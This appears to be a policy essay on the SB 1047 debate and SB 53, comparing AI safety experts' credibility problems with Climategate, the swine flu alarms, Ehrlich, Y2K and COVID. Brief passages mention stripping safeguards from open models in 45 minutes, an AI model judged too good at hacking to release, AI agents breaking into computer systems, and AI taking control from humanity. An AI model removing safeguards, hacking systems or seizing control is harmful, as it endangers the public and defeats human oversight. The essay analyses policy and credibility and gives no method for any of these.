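Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest. Even if Gray Swan never audited anyone, a law that made companies test for dangerous abilities would probably have increased demand for testing tools. But nobody identified a provision that he had written to help the company, and he gave up his stake within about a week of the article. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, values the stake at roughly $20 million on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If that is roughly correct, Hendrycks gave up a lot of money to show he was sincere. Ball still raised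 the conflict again in August, and Fortune was still recounting it in November. Hendrycks could have avoided most of this damage by giving up the stake before he began to campaign.

Li had a business interest too. She had founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the firm leading the campaign against the bill. Her Fortune article opposing the bill did not mention the company, and neither did Pelosi or the members of Congress when they cited her as an authority. Her opposition may have been sincere, and it isn't clear that the bill would have covered World Labs. But Hendrycks's conflict of interest became a news story, while Li's did not stop Newsom from choosing her to help write California's next set of guardrails.

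### Capture and science fiction

Some critics also feared regulatory capture, which was the least accurate of the attacks. Google, Meta and OpenAI, among the richest AI companies in the world, fought the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator said they were defending "little tech", but Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect that both had invested in OpenAI.

The charge that the harms were speculative deserves more respect. Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" while mostly ignoring proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that extinction was not the bill's focus, and that the legislature was considering about 30 other AI bills, several of them on deepfakes and discrimination. He was right about the text, but the Center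 for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so opponents had some reason to think its fears went beyond the bill.

Hinton, Bengio and two other professors rejected the phrase "science fiction" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades", and that rejecting the bill would look like a mistake within a year. Their warnings have a mixed record so far. A later trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 AI models for novices attempting virus-related laboratory work. The warnings about cyberattacks have held up better, since by April 2026 Anthropic had built a model it considered too good at hacking to release.

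### Jail, kill switches and start-ups

Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". An early version of the bill would have made developers sign safety documents under penalty of perjury, but in California perjury means stating something you know to be untrue. a16z was closer to the truth when it wrote that misrepresenting a model's abilities could lead to jail. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) also reasonably complained that executives would have to swear to guesses about what a new model might do. Legislators removed the perjury clause, but the rumour about jail persisted.

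Li's objections in Fortune (2024) influenced politicians more. She wrote that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded software that somebody might later delete. Brookings found it hard to tell whether she had misread the bill. A June amendment exempted copies and modified versions outside the developer's control, but another phrase still seemed to apply the requirement to every covered model. Legislators fixed that in August.

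A jury might still have decided that releasing a dangerous open model was not reasonable care because, as Brookings notes, people could strip the safeguards from the best open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Existing negligence law might have led to the same result, but the bill would have given companies one more reason not to publish their models.

The claims about start-ups were mostly wrong, because the final text required a training cost above $100 million as well as computing above 10²⁶ operations. Li worried about "budding coders and entrepreneurs", but few of them spend that much on training. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the thresholds would soon reach much smaller firms, since the computing used to train leading models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have a successor above the computing threshold within a year.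 The successor would still have to exceed the cost threshold, which officials could not lower, although they could change the computing threshold from 2027.

Wiener made a misleading claim too. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (1 July 2024), he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected safety "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The bill did not contain that limit at the time, which is why Anthropic asked for a similar one that month. A founder who checked the letter against the bill would have had reason to distrust the rest of the letter.

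### Votes and polls

The Senate first passed the bill in May, 32 to 1. After three months of attacks, the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition had grown, but about three-quarters of those voting still supported the bill.

The poll results varied widely because the pollsters described the bill differently. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, ran several of the polls.

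| Poll (2024) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| May, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | not reported |
| July, AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| Early August, AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| August, promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| September, AIPI with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

The poll that the Chamber promoted, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), told respondents that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave no argument for the bill. Even then, fewer than half opposed it. AIPI's July question gave arguments for and against the bill, but AIPI had chosen them itself.

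The best poll is the September one, because a supporter and a critic agreed on the wording. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The bill led by 37 points when people read a description with a short argument from each side. When the pollsters set out fuller arguments, people favoured the supporters by 26 points, and that lead fell to 15 points, 48% to 33%, when the pollsters listed the people and groups on each side. The famous names on the supporters' side apparently did not win over many people. But this was not an experiment, and the question with the names also repeated the arguments, so the names may not have caused the drop.

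### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) mainly objected to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a company used its model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI abilities were heading.

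In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not mention effective altruism, Open Philanthropy or Hendrycks.

Alexander found the argument about small models not credible, since the bill's opponents had spent months demanding that it leave small developers alone. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's worry, expressed at a San Francisco conference on 17 September, about a chilling effect on open-source developers, because stricter rules for small models would have increased that effect. A better version of his argument is that the state should regulate how businesses use AI, not how companies build it. But rules on business use would do little to stop a terrorist from misusing a downloaded model.

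### How much credibility explains

Lost credibility probably explains only a small part of the veto. Legislators had heard the accusations about money and Gray Swan before they voted, and most still supported the bill. Newsom didn't cite those accusations or call the danger imaginary in his veto message, though either would have pleased the bill's opponents. But his demand for evidence suggests he found the experts' case incomplete, and he might have had doubts about the experts themselves that he left out of the message.

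The opponents' credibility seems to have mattered more. Hinton and Bengio were as eminent as any scientists in the field, but so was LeCun, and Li had the advantage of working in California. Pelosi's statement called Li the state's top AI academic. A governor who could not settle the technical argument could veto the bill and say he was listening to scientists, without thinking badly of Hinton.

Lobbying is at least as good an explanation for Newsom's veto. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, the lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of his own Covid rules. Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Alexander points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who reportedly lobbied against the bill. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. This doesn't prove that Newsom was returning a favour, but it means the bill's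 opponents had access to him that the experts lacked.

Opposition from Pelosi and her Democratic colleagues made a veto easier for Newsom, because he would not be siding with Republicans. They had other possible motives for opposing the bill. Lovely calculated that Lofgren and two other Silicon Valley representatives had received $4.2 million over their careers from technology companies, investors and their employees. Wiener was also interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress, and running for it could have meant competing against her daughter.

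The bill combined audits, shutdown powers, liability, customer checks and a new board, which gave all these people something to object to. Even a legislator who liked most of it could find a reason to oppose it. After the veto, Ball suggested that supporters try one piece at a time, and they more or less did.

### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise the state. Li, who had been the bill's most influential scientific critic, led it with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Li and the other experts were unsure whether the most extreme warnings of catastrophe were right, but thought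 inaction would do great harm if they were.

Wiener used the report to expand a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Wiener | Wiener |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
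| Main expert backing | Scientists' letters | The governor's own panel |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish it and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it |
| Audits and shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No such rule |
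| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed it |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It mostly requires companies to tell the public what they already do, and its maximum fine is $1 million. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have faced a $100 million fine for a first violation. Industry groups and Andreessen Horowitz still objected to SB 53, and OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies that followed federal or European rules as compliant, but opponents did not campaign on the scale they had in 2024.

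The campaigners were mostly the same, with Wiener still the author and two of the three sponsors returning. The new sponsor, the Secure AI Project, was arguably an easier target than the group it replaced, since its co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX Future Fund for Sam Bankman-Fried. The bill survived anyway, which suggests that ties to effective altruism were not enough to defeat a bill. The important new messenger was Li's panel, which Newsom could not easily ignore because he had appointed it.

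Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to the largest models, and it adds a test based on the company's revenue, so it does even less about small but dangerous models. The revenue test arguably follows his panel's advice not to rely on computing power alone, but it doesn't answer his original objection. The lower cost to companies and the approval of his own experts are more convincing explanations.

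Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 can't show whether the panel or the bill's weaker terms mattered more to Newsom's decision to sign, because both changed together. The panel might have persuaded him to sign a bill as strong as SB 1047, or he might have signed SB 53 without any panel. AI had also advanced for another year, and Congress had still not passed a safety law. The comparison does show that the experts' reputation did not prevent a law, and that their opponents' false claims about jail did not discredit the opponents for long.

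Some of SB 1047's stronger provisions have since become law in other states. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, the same deadline as SB 1047. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a requirement for annual outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). California has been more cautious. In September 2026 it created an official status for organisations that evaluate AI systems, but developers don't have to hire one.

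## How other expert communities lost and regained credibility

California passed an AI safety law a year after Newsom's veto, but a year is too short to show whether damaged credibility recovers. Climate scientists, flu advisers, population forecasters, Y2K engineers and pandemic health officials have faced similar accusations, most of them long enough ago to show which accusations lasted.

### Climate scientists and the leaked emails

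In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and posted more than 1,000 emails and documents online. Critics said the emails showed scientists exaggerating global warming, suppressing research they disliked, and conspiring to delete messages that freedom of information law might force them to release. In the most quoted email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described a "trick" to "hide the decline" in some tree-ring records, which had stopped matching the rise in measured temperatures. Critics then publicised a real error by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose latest assessment had said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued.

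Sir Muir Russell led the most thorough inquiry into the emails, the Independent Climate Change E-mails Review. His team showed that any researcher could download the temperature records from their original sources and calculate the trend, so the unit could not have hidden or altered them. The team concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt, but it was much harsher about their secrecy. The scientists had answered reasonable requests defensively and might have deleted emails so that no one could request them later. The graph they supplied for a 1999 report was also misleading, because they did not explain that they had cut off the tree-ring data and spliced in other data.

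The university had commissioned both this inquiry and another one, which made them easier to criticize. British MPs, who had already called for more openness (UK Parliament, *Climate science 'must become more transparent'*, 2010), reviewed both inquiries. According to UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011), the MPs found that Russell had not fully investigated the deletions, and that they had only the university head's word that the emails still existed. Times Higher Education's *Climategate inquiries criticised* (2011) adds that the university saw Russell's report before publication, and that one MP wanted to complain that neither panel included a reputable critic of the unit. In *Climategate Inquiries*, Montford objects that the investigations were hurried. These complaints hardly affect the finding about temperatures, because anyone can repeat the check, but they do matter for the deleted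 emails, where outsiders have to trust the panel.

The glacier mistake came from a more ordinary lapse in review. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a report by the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies, traced the mistake through the IPCC's records. Six experts read the first draft of the passage without objecting. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that it had the glaciers vanishing by 2035 while the next sentence had them only shrinking, and another supplied references that contradicted the passage. The authors changed nothing, and the editors failed to make them respond. The council also found authors expressing "high confidence" in statements too vague to refute, a fault that undated warnings about AI often share.

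*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) measures how much trust the scientists lost by comparing Americans' survey answers from late 2008 with those from the weeks after the leak. The last column of the table comes from the same survey series, as reported in *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities.

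| Americans who | Late 2008 | January 2010 | May 2011 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| Think humans mostly cause it | 57% | 47% | 47% | 59% |
| Are worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% | 66% |
| Trust scientists on the subject | 83% | 74% | 76% | not reported |

The emails can explain only part of the drop. Only 29% of Americans had heard of them by January 2010, unemployment had soared, and other pollsters had recorded falling concern months before the leak. About a quarter of adults had followed the story, and 53% of those said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, which comes to about 13% of the country. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 80% of conservatives who followed it reported losing trust, compared with 9% of liberals. These figures come from fewer than 300 people, some of whom probably distrusted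 climate scientists already and welcomed a reason to do so. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes a study of web searches in which bursts of interest faded quickly, with no sign of a lasting rise in scepticism.

The IPCC announced in June 2012 that it had finished its reforms, 31 months after the leak and after the scandal itself had ended (IPCC, 2012). It had adopted a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy and one-term limits for its leaders. It rejected the council's recommendation to elect the head of its secretariat, explaining that UN bodies normally appoint such people. The council had also wanted three independent members on a new executive committee, but *Major Reform Set for Intergovernmental Climate Panel to Restore Public Trust* (Schiermeier) describes a committee of 13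 made up of the panel's own officers. Climate Audit's *IPCC Sabotages an Interacademy Recommendation* (2011) was written by a hostile blogger, and "sabotages" is a strong word, but he was right that the IPCC had dropped the outsiders who would have made the committee more credible.

Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2012), in *The legacy of climategate*, note that several investigations found no fraud or scientific misconduct, but Americans remain politically divided over climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans support more federal climate policy. In the decade that the Pew Research Center has asked the question, the gap has never been below 51 points. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who blame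 warming mostly on human activity has also barely changed in that decade. The partisan divide was already growing before the Climategate emails came out in 2009, so the emails didn't create it.

Raman and Pearce (2020) suggest in *Learning the lessons of Climategate* that clearing the scientists did little to end the dispute because both sides treated climate policy as something a scientific consensus could settle. In their view, this gave anyone who disliked the policy a reason to attack the science. Raman and Pearce want public arguments for climate policy to rest on more than scientific agreement.

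### Two swine flu alarms

In early 1976 a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic killed a soldier at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and infected about 230 others. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March. Officials stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine was causing roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse people, for every 100,000 vaccinations.

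Critics accused officials of frightening a president into a needless and harmful programme, and some suspected Ford of playing for votes in an election year. The next administration dismissed Sencer and asked two Harvard academics, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to investigate what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) they blamed overconfidence more than bad faith. Specialists had agreed that a pandemic was possible, but their private estimates ranged from about 2% to 20% or more, and nobody told the president that. Officials had also decided to use the vaccine when they decided to make it, although they could have stockpiled it and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else.

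There is little evidence of a lasting loss of trust in scientists after 1976. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites survey data from 1973 onwards in which more than 80% of Americans consistently had at least some confidence in the scientific community. That question is too broad to detect a loss of trust in flu advisers alone, and nobody seems to have asked a narrower one. American officials applied the practical lesson of 1976 when a new swine flu virus appeared in 2009. They ordered vaccine first and announced that they would decide later whether to use it.

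The World Health Organization (WHO) declared H1N1 swine flu a pandemic in June 2009. Most cases were mild, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. A year later, the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reported that scientists who had helped write earlier WHO advice on pandemic drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers, and that the WHO had not disclosed this. The WHO had also kept secret who sat on the committee that advised it on the declaration. Members of the Council of Europe's assembly accused the WHO of causing an unjustified scare.

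The WHO asked Fineberg, by then the head of the US Institute of Medicine, to chair the inquiry. His committee reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence that drug companies had influenced the WHO's decisions. It could not rule out that an adviser had been swayed, since people can be biased without leaving a record, but the charge of corruption remained unsupported. The committee did criticise the WHO for its secrecy about the advisers, its poor handling of conflicts of interest, and its failure to say clearly how severe the pandemic was.

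Later research also made the WHO's original alarm look more justified. A 2012 study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, roughly 15 times the 18,500 or so deaths that laboratories had confirmed. Most victims had never been tested, so anyone who judged the WHO by the confirmed deaths would have underestimated the threat.

France has unusually clear data on trust. Its government bought 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine for 64 million people, but only about 8% of them got vaccinated. The share of French adults who opposed vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, and was still around a quarter in 2016. The WHO repaired its procedures much faster, though French parents who had stopped trusting vaccines probably never heard about it. It named its advisers in August 2010 and has named the members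 of later emergency committees from the start.

### Paul Ehrlich's famine and Julian Simon's metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s, and his critics were right that this prediction was wrong. Famines did kill several million people in that decade, but food production grew faster than population, largely because farmers in Asia adopted new varieties of wheat and rice.

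The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find substitutes for scarce materials and better ways to produce them, so in 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the price of the $1,000 basket fell to about $424 in 1980 dollars, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

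The bet is weaker evidence than Simon's supporters suggest when they cite it as proof that environmental doom is always a false alarm. Metal prices were unusually high in 1980, and economists who reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich's side would have won more often than not. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Ehrlich would have won on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. Metal prices are also a poor guide to famine. Ehrlich's failed prediction about starvation should count against him far more than the lost bet, because he used that prediction to justify drastic population control.

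No official body investigated Ehrlich, but the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on population in 1986. Its experts concluded that slower population growth would help most poor countries, although they found little reason to expect growth to exhaust the world's resources. American policy had already changed by 1984, when the Reagan administration called population growth in itself "a neutral phenomenon" at a UN conference in Mexico City. That was a clear retreat from the alarm of the early 1970s, but it doesn't show that officials had lost faith in the forecasters, because a new party had taken power.

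Ehrlich made little effort to repair his credibility. In a 2009 essay, he and his wife Anne wrote that the book's worst flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic about the future". More than 50 years after publication, people still cite him as an example of failed prophecy. His colleague John Holdren, who had helped choose the five metals, fared better and became President Obama's science adviser in 2009. A Republican senator questioned him about an old estimate that climate change might cause a billion deaths from famine by 2020, but the Senate confirmed him without opposition. A reputation for bad forecasts evidently does not rule out a senior post, at least when the president's party controls the Senate.

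### Y2K, a warning that people acted on

For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, banks and power stations might fail. Organisations worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that consultants had invented or inflated the danger to sell their services.

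A US Senate committee that had followed the Y2K work published its final report in February 2000 under the title *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. There are no good surveys of trust in software engineers from before and after Y2K. The damage is therefore mostly visible in how people use "Y2K" to mean a panic over nothing, even though engineers have spent more than 25 years explaining that they fixed the problem.

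Their explanation is hard to test because repaired systems should have got through the New Year without serious trouble whether or not the bug was dangerous. The useful evidence comes from systems that nobody repaired. Suppose engineers think 20% of unrepaired companies would have had a serious failure, while sceptics think only 1% would. In a sample of 20 such companies, the chance of seeing no serious failure is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, if the engineers are right, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if the sceptics are. Someone who initially thought both sides equally likely to be right, and then saw no failures, should give the engineers only about a 1.4% chance of being right.

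The evidence is mixed. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States, yet had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin takes this as a sign that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders reply that such countries depended less on old computers and could copy repairs that others had paid for. Engineers had also seen systems fail when they set the clocks forward in tests. Some faults were also missed. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer got the ages of more than 150 pregnant women wrong and so miscalculated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

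The bug was probably dangerous for banks and other organisations with old, connected systems, but the danger was probably exaggerated for small businesses that could have fixed problems as they appeared. To tell the real danger from the exaggeration, governments would have needed to record what the tests found and compare repaired systems with neglected ones. AI safety researchers can make a similar comparison by testing models with their safeguards removed, as the virus laboratory trial did with its unfiltered models. If they don't, and a decade passes without an AI-assisted attack, nobody will be able to tell whether the safeguards worked or weren't needed.

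### Health officials after COVID-19

Critics of public health officials in the COVID-19 pandemic said that they had changed their advice without explanation, hidden their uncertainty, ignored the costs of closing schools and businesses, and dismissed the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory. Prominent officials later conceded some of this:

- **Masks.** In March 2020 Anthony Fauci said people had no reason to walk around in a mask. He later explained that experts had been worried about running short of masks for health workers.
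- **Airborne spread.** The WHO announced in March 2020 that the virus was not airborne. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said as she left in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.
- **Vaccines.** Rochelle Walensky, who then ran the CDC, said in 2022 that there had been "too little caution and too much optimism" about how well they would work.
- **Closures.** Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, said in 2023 that public health officials had put infinite value on saving a life and none on the disruption to everything else.

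The mask advice probably did the most harm of these, because people who learned that a shortage had influenced it had reason to doubt officials' honesty as well as their competence in judging a new virus.

The United States never set up an independent inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic that both parties accepted. Republicans on a House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that the virus had most likely leaked from a laboratory, and Democrats on the same subcommittee published a separate report. American intelligence agencies also disagree about the origin. Britain appointed a retired judge, Heather Hallett, who can at least criticise officials harshly without seeming partisan. She faulted ministers and their advisers for groupthink and for preparing for the wrong pandemic, influenza.

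Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists* (January 2026) reports that 77% of U.S. adults have at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests, down from 87% in April 2020. The figure is 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Republicans' confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has stayed about the same since. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports that Democrats are also far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in making policy.

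Officials' mistakes can't fully explain the loss of confidence. Pew Research Center found that confidence in all eight groups it asked about, including the military and business leaders, fell between 2020 and 2023. Republicans and Democrats also heard the same advice about masks, but many Republicans supported a president who was arguing with the people who gave it.

Most of the admissions came after Republican confidence had fallen, and it did not recover. The admissions may still have helped, because confidence might otherwise have kept falling. Walensky also announced a reorganisation of the CDC in August 2022, saying that its response had not reliably met expectations. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and said he was restoring public trust. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines long before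 the pandemic, so his decision is weak evidence of how much damage the mistakes did. But it shows how an official can use a general loss of trust against experts who had no part in causing it.

### Which charges faded

Accusations of fraud and corruption faded most, at least among officials. An inquiry could check them against temperature records or committee decisions, and accusers eventually had to produce evidence. The accusations never disappeared among committed critics, some of whom also rejected the inquiries.

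Complaints about secrecy lasted longer because they were true. Russell found that climate scientists had withheld information, and Fineberg found that the WHO had withheld information about its advisers. In both cases, hiding something fairly harmless had made the worst accusations easier to believe. Institutions could answer such complaints by changing their rules. The WHO took 14 months to disclose its advisers' names, and the IPCC took more than two and a half years to complete its reforms.

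Political identity has been the most lasting problem. Russell could investigate whether Jones had falsified data, but no panel can convince a sceptical Republican that climate scientists are not on the Democrats' side. That distrust remained after every inquiry into the emails, and Trump relied on it when he compared warnings about AI to those about climate change.

Failed forecasts harm some experts' reputations for longer than others'. Ehrlich's have hurt his credibility for decades, whereas the false flu alarm of 1976 did not stop Americans from listening to flu advisers in 2009. The advisers' agencies had changed their methods, and people could judge them by their other work. Ehrlich was known mostly for his predictions, and he defended them.

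### Where the comparison with AI fails

The flu advisers and climate scientists worked through established institutions. When the IPCC made a mistake, the UN secretary-general could order a review, and 194 governments could vote on what to change. AI safety has no equivalent institution. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest, but its chair cannot correct a forecast by Dario Amodei or require a campaign group to disclose its donors. Even an excellent inquiry into one company or nonprofit would do little to change the reputation of the rest of the field.

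These fields also had past events or tests to study. Flu specialists knew about the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and the East Anglia researchers had temperature records going back to 1850. Y2K engineers could set a clock forward to see what happened. Researchers can study AI agents that break into computer systems, but they have no past case of AI taking control from humanity. Ehrlich, whose predictions proved wrong, is probably the closest comparison on that question, because he too extrapolated from trends to predict a disaster on a scale nobody had seen.

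Most of these experts did not work for companies that sold the hazard. Vaccine makers and Y2K consultants profited from the remedy, which was reason enough for suspicion. But many AI safety experts work for the companies building the systems they warn about. The climate equivalent would be oil companies employing a large share of the world's climate scientists, with oil chief executives giving some of the gravest warnings. Fineberg's committee could look for signs that drug companies had influenced the WHO from outside. At an AI company, the same executive may give the warning and sell the product, so the conflict of interest would not show up as outside influence.

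AI safety experts may also have less time to regain credibility. The IPCC had until its next major assessment, due in 2013 and 2014, to put its reforms into practice, and the French were still wary of vaccines years after the swine flu pandemic had ended. In November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, earlier than they had previously forecast, unless companies deliberately slowed down. If they are right, the most important decisions will come before AI safety experts could complete reforms like the IPCC's. If they are wrong, that will be clear fairly soon, and the experts will have to explain another missed date.

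## Which damage safety experts can avoid

Safety experts may have little time to repair their reputation, so they should start with the damage they can do something about. A loss of credibility is avoidable if they could have prevented it by acting differently, and structural if it follows from the subject or the political setting whatever they do.

### Three conditions

Damage to experts' credibility is avoidable if they could have acted differently, if doing so would have changed the listener's judgement, and if the drawbacks of doing so would have been smaller than the damage.

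Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan meets all three conditions. He could have given it up before he campaigned for SB 1047, opponents would have lost their best personal attack on him, and he later gave up the same money anyway. Helping with President Biden's executive order doesn't meet all three, because refusing would have required too great a sacrifice. Experts who refused would have looked less like Democrats, but they would have abandoned the only federal safety policy on offer.

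| Cause of damage | Verdict | Reason | Cost of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few donors | Mostly structural | Hardly anyone else offered to pay for the work | Much of the field's budget |
| Conflicts of interest that reporters find first | Avoidable | Experts know what they own and can disclose it or give it up early | Usually small, occasionally millions of dollars |
| Ties to effective altruism | Partly avoidable | Nobody can undo past membership, but a straight answer about it avoids looking evasive | Some awkward conversations |
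| Warnings that seem to help AI companies | Mostly structural | Critics make the charge even against professors with no company ties | Jobs, access and inside knowledge |
| Party politics | Mostly structural | Party leaders took opposite sides although experts had briefed both parties for years | Refusing to work with whichever party governs |
| Missed deadlines | Avoidable | Forecasters choose how confident to sound and what a forecast covers | Fewer headlines |
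| No past catastrophe to study | Structural | The decisive evidence would arrive with the disaster | Not for sale at any price |
| Arguments that officials can't use | Partly avoidable | Experts lack a reliable probability, but they can offer tests, policy options and break-even figures | Analysts' time |

These verdicts are judgements, because nobody can test what would have happened over the past four years if experts had been more careful. Hindsight also makes mistakes look more avoidable than they were. Dario Amodei's forecast about code is a fair example of avoidable damage only because he could have known in March 2025 that most programmers worked at companies much slower to adopt AI than his own.

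### What the experts can't change

Some of the damage is structural. Many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies building it, and several of those companies' founders were worried about AI from the start. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compares this to people who feared climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Outsiders can reasonably find this arrangement suspicious, and an individual expert can do nothing about it except work elsewhere.

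Opponents also benefit from discrediting whoever gives the warning, and they have far better access to policymakers. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. If an expert answers one charge, these opponents can switch to another.

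The field is also too small to do without large donors. The same essay counts about 45 organisations and 500 people working on AI safety governance worldwide, while the UN climate talks have admitted 3,907 nongovernmental organisations as observers. Unlike a movement of that size, 500 specialists can't rely on membership fees to survive the loss of a foundation.

### More donors and better records

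Disclosing funding takes little effort and stops a reporter from presenting an ordinary grant as a secret, but it doesn't make advice less biased, as the experiment with the jar of coins showed. More varied funding could help more. In *The Flood*, the policy commentator Anton Leicht expects employees of AI companies to give away fortunes after the companies go public, but he sees only a handful of advocacy groups ready to receive the money, and those mostly share one political strategy. He wants donors to build separate groups with a range of politics before the money arrives.

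The formula for correlated experts can be used to estimate the benefit. Twenty experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent ones. Suppose they instead belong to four groups of five, with the same correlation inside each group and none between groups. Each group is worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent experts, and all four together about 6.7. Real groups would fall short of that, especially if people who got rich at the same two companies funded all of them.

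Dated forecasts about smaller events would let listeners judge an expert's skill without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose an expert publishes 20 yes-or-no forecasts for the coming year, on questions where a guess would be right half the time, and gets 14 right. Someone who is right 70% of the time is about five times as likely to produce that record as someone guessing. A legislator who initially thought the expert was equally likely to be either should now be about 84% confident that the expert has skill. Somebody else should choose the questions, because an expert could pick easy ones.

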